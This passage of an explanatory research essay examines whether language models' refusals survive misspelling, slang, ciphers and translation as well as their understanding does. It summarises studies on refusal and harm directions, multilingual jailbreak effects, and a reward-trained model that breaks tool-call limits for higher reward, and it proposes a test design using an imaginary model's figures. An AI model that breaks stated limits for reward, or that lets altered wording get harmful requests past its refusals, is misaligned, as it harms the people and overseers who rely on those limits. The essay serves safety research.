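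Translation is a much larger change than a typo. It replaces nearly every word and requires a new vocabulary and grammar, whereas a typo such as "befroe" leaves the rest of the question in familiar English. Misspelling had little effect on average in SORRY-Bench. The language studies show that understanding a request doesn't always predict refusing it, and that a refusal count alone can mislead in either direction. They don't show how well understanding predicts refusal in misspelled English, which capable models read well.

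### Why safety might transfer less well than skill

One likely reason is that safety training is much smaller and narrower than general training.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that better training data might not be enough, because safe behaviour can be harder to generalise by nature. Suppose a learner has practised one task and then meets a slightly different one. If the right behaviour is also only slightly different, the learner can make a good guess. If it may be very different, practice on the first task helps little. The *Lipschitz constant* measures the worst case. For a rule f that turns a task V into the right behaviour f(V), it is

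Lip(f) = the largest value of ‖f(V₁) − f(V₂)‖ / ‖V₁ − V₂‖

where the double bars measure size. A large constant means that a small change of task can demand a large change of behaviour.

The researchers studied a standard problem in control theory, in which a controller keeps a system near a target at low cost. An "unsafe" controller is the best one if nobody is trying to disturb the system, and a "safe" controller prepares for the worst disturbances of a given size. Under some technical conditions, they proved that

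Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(unsafe)

Here A describes how the system's present state carries over to the next moment, B how the controller's actions affect it, and R how heavily those actions are penalised. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how A, B and R relate to one another. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the multiplier is 1/(6‖A‖). It is 3.3 when ‖A‖ = 0.05, so the rule for safe control is at least 3.3 times as steep. When ‖A‖ = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.83, which is too low to show that the rule for safe control is steeper. The rule was still steeper in every case the researchers estimated numerically.

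They then trained learners to imitate either a teacher that behaved safely or one that ignored safety. The table shows how far each learner's behaviour was from its teacher's. The units differ between settings, so only figures within the same setting can be compared.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Control problem | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
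| Simulated drone | Avoids dangerous areas | 0.6 | 145 |
| Simulated drone | Withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Simulated drone | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language model handling customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Language model handling customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The last setting is the most relevant to chatbots and has the smallest effect. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters imitated GPT-5.2, either with or without safety instructions. On new tasks, the Llama model's error rose by 57% when GPT-5.2 had safety instructions and by 7% when it did not. Safety here meant things like warning the user about an invalid email address, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about refusing harmful requests.

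Slutzky and colleagues also didn't reword any task. To a model that responded only to meaning, a paraphrase would not be a new task. Their result could still matter for wording if an unusual spelling slightly shifts the model's internal representation of a request. A harmless request and a harmful one may differ by a single word and need opposite replies, so a small shift might change the model's decision. The same shift would matter less in a task where similar questions have similar answers. This is a plausible extension of the theory, but the experiments don't test it.

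### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Another explanation comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which identified one *direction* inside models for harmfulness and another for refusal. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in a model's internal values, and researchers can *steer* the model by adding that pattern while it runs. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement about harm. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, and presumably can also represent one as harmful and still comply.

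*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) applies this idea to languages by examining a multilingual model. A simple program could identify the language of a request 99.6% of the time from the first layer, but only 40% of the time from layer 11, where guessing would be right 17% of the time. The middle of the network had therefore removed much of the surface form. The signal for harm appears in this shared middle region. The change that accompanies a refusal grows large only in later layers, and its cosine similarity to the harm direction never exceeds 0.10 in absolute value. The effect of artificially adding the harm signal at layer 10 faded before the output. A model built like this could detect harm about equally well in several languages and still refuse harmful requests more reliably in some languages than in others.

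The low similarity between the harm and refusal directions is weak evidence by itself, because a later layer could use the harm signal to produce a refusal signal in a completely different direction. The steering results are stronger evidence because they show that one signal can change without the other.

One experiment by Nawal and colleagues fits this account. They kept the request in English and told the four commercial models to answer either in English or in the language of a translated page. In cases where the models fetched the page under both instructions, harmful replies rose from 50.3% to 57.4% when the answer had to be in the page's language. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English. Difficulty reading the request can't explain this, because the request hadn't changed. The effect was 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi but indistinguishable from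 zero in Igbo and Swahili, so it doesn't appear to be general across languages.

If the problem is weak coupling between the harmfulness and refusal directions, training might strengthen it. *HARC* (2026) describes a method that ties the two directions together and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

### Restraint that survived rewording

The best evidence for the prediction comes from a study of a different kind of safety. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to complete office tasks with tools. Some tasks came with a rule, such as a maximum number of calls to an outside service, and the model could earn a higher reward by breaking it. Shen trained one version on the reward alone and another with a one-point penalty each time it broke a rule.

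Shen tested both versions and the original model on 24 new tasks, with the limits stated in their usual wording and in equivalent wording. The table counts attempts in which a model broke the limit and earned more than it could have by following the rules.

| Limit | Wording | Original model | Trained on reward alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall limit, at three levels | Usual | 6 of 144 | 68 of 144 | 0 of 144 |
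| One overall limit, at three levels | Equivalent | 4 of 144 | 67 of 144 | 1 of 144 |
| A limit for each account, new to the model | Usual | 10 of 48 | 40 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| A limit for each account, new to the model | Equivalent | 5 of 48 | 35 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Rewording made no visible difference to the restraint the model learned in training. The model hadn't become overly cautious either. When the tasks allowed more calls, it used the extra allowance in 94 of 96 attempts and did nearly as much work as the version trained on reward alone. It was therefore robust to rewording but sensitive to a change in what the rules permitted. However, the violation counts leave out less profitable violations. With those included, the model trained with the penalty broke the account limits in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the original model.

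Restraint carried over less well to a different kind of task. In one experiment, Shen trained the model only on repairing software and then tested it on allocating resources. It broke limits profitably in 27% of attempts, well below the 45% for the version trained on reward alone but close to the original model's 32%. Shen's results and those of Slutzky and colleagues are both consistent with restraint that survives new wording but weakens on new tasks.

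Wording may have mattered so little because Shen's model, unlike most chatbots, learned the skill and the restraint from the same tasks, which a language model had written up in many different settings. The result shows that safety can transfer across wording when the safety training is varied enough, at least in one small model. It doesn't show that the refusals of commercial chatbots have this property. The equivalent wordings were also all in ordinary English, with no slang, typos or ciphers.

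### A test that could settle the matter

A direct test would compare how much competence and how much refusal survive the same changes. It could start with pairs of requests that are as alike as possible, one harmless and one harmful, such as asking for help to get back into one's own email account or into someone else's. Azime and colleagues built something close to this by writing two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. The tester would then:

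1. Put both requests in each pair through identical changes, including misspelling, paraphrase, slang and a cipher, and have readers confirm that the meaning survived.
2. Ask the model, in a separate conversation, what each request wants. If the model refuses even this question, its answer for the harmless twin can serve as a substitute.
3. Send the requests normally and label each reply as help, refusal or failure to produce a usable answer.
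4. Repeat the original wordings to measure random variation.

For competence, the tester can divide the probe score on the altered form by the score on the clean form. For refusal, the useful quantity is the *gap* between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has a gap of zero. So

retained refusal = 100 × gap on altered form / gap on clean form

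The refusal rate on harmless requests plays the same role here as guessing does in R. The figures below describe an imaginary model. The probe score is for the harmful requests.

| Form | Probe passed | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Gap | Retained competence | Retained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 90% | 10% | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Misspelled | 94% | 86% | 10% | 76 | 98% | 95% |
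| Slang | 92% | 66% | 10% | 56 | 96% | 70% |
| Phonetic alphabet | 90% | 95% | 75% | 20 | 94% | 25% |
| Hard cipher | 24% | 14% | 10% | 4 | 25% | 5% |

This model behaves as predicted on misspelled text but not on slang. Out of 100 harmful requests in slang, it fails to refuse 34 and misunderstands 8, so it must have understood at least 26 of those it didn't refuse. In clean text that number can't be above 10. The phonetic alphabet produces the highest refusal rate in the table, which would look like an improvement in a test with only harmful requests, but the model refuses nearly anything in that alphabet. The cipher result tells us little about safety, because the model can seldom read the requests. The labels from step 3 are needed to determine whether its other replies are harmful or merely useless.

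Detecting small differences would require a fairly large test. With 400 harmful requests, if one in ten switches between refused and not refused, the margin of error on the change in the refusal rate is about 3 percentage points either way. The ratio for retained refusal is even less certain because it also depends on the harmless requests.

Results from one model could reflect a quirk of its training, so the comparison has to cover many models and forms. If retained refusal stays close to retained competence across them, competence on altered text is a fair guide to safety on it. If refusal falls behind mainly in forms that are common in ordinary text but rare in safety data, the likely cause is narrow safety training. If the loss persists after developers add those forms to the safety data, that would favour an explanation like Slutzky and colleagues' or a weak connection between detecting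 harm and refusing. Researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether altering the text weakened the harm signal.
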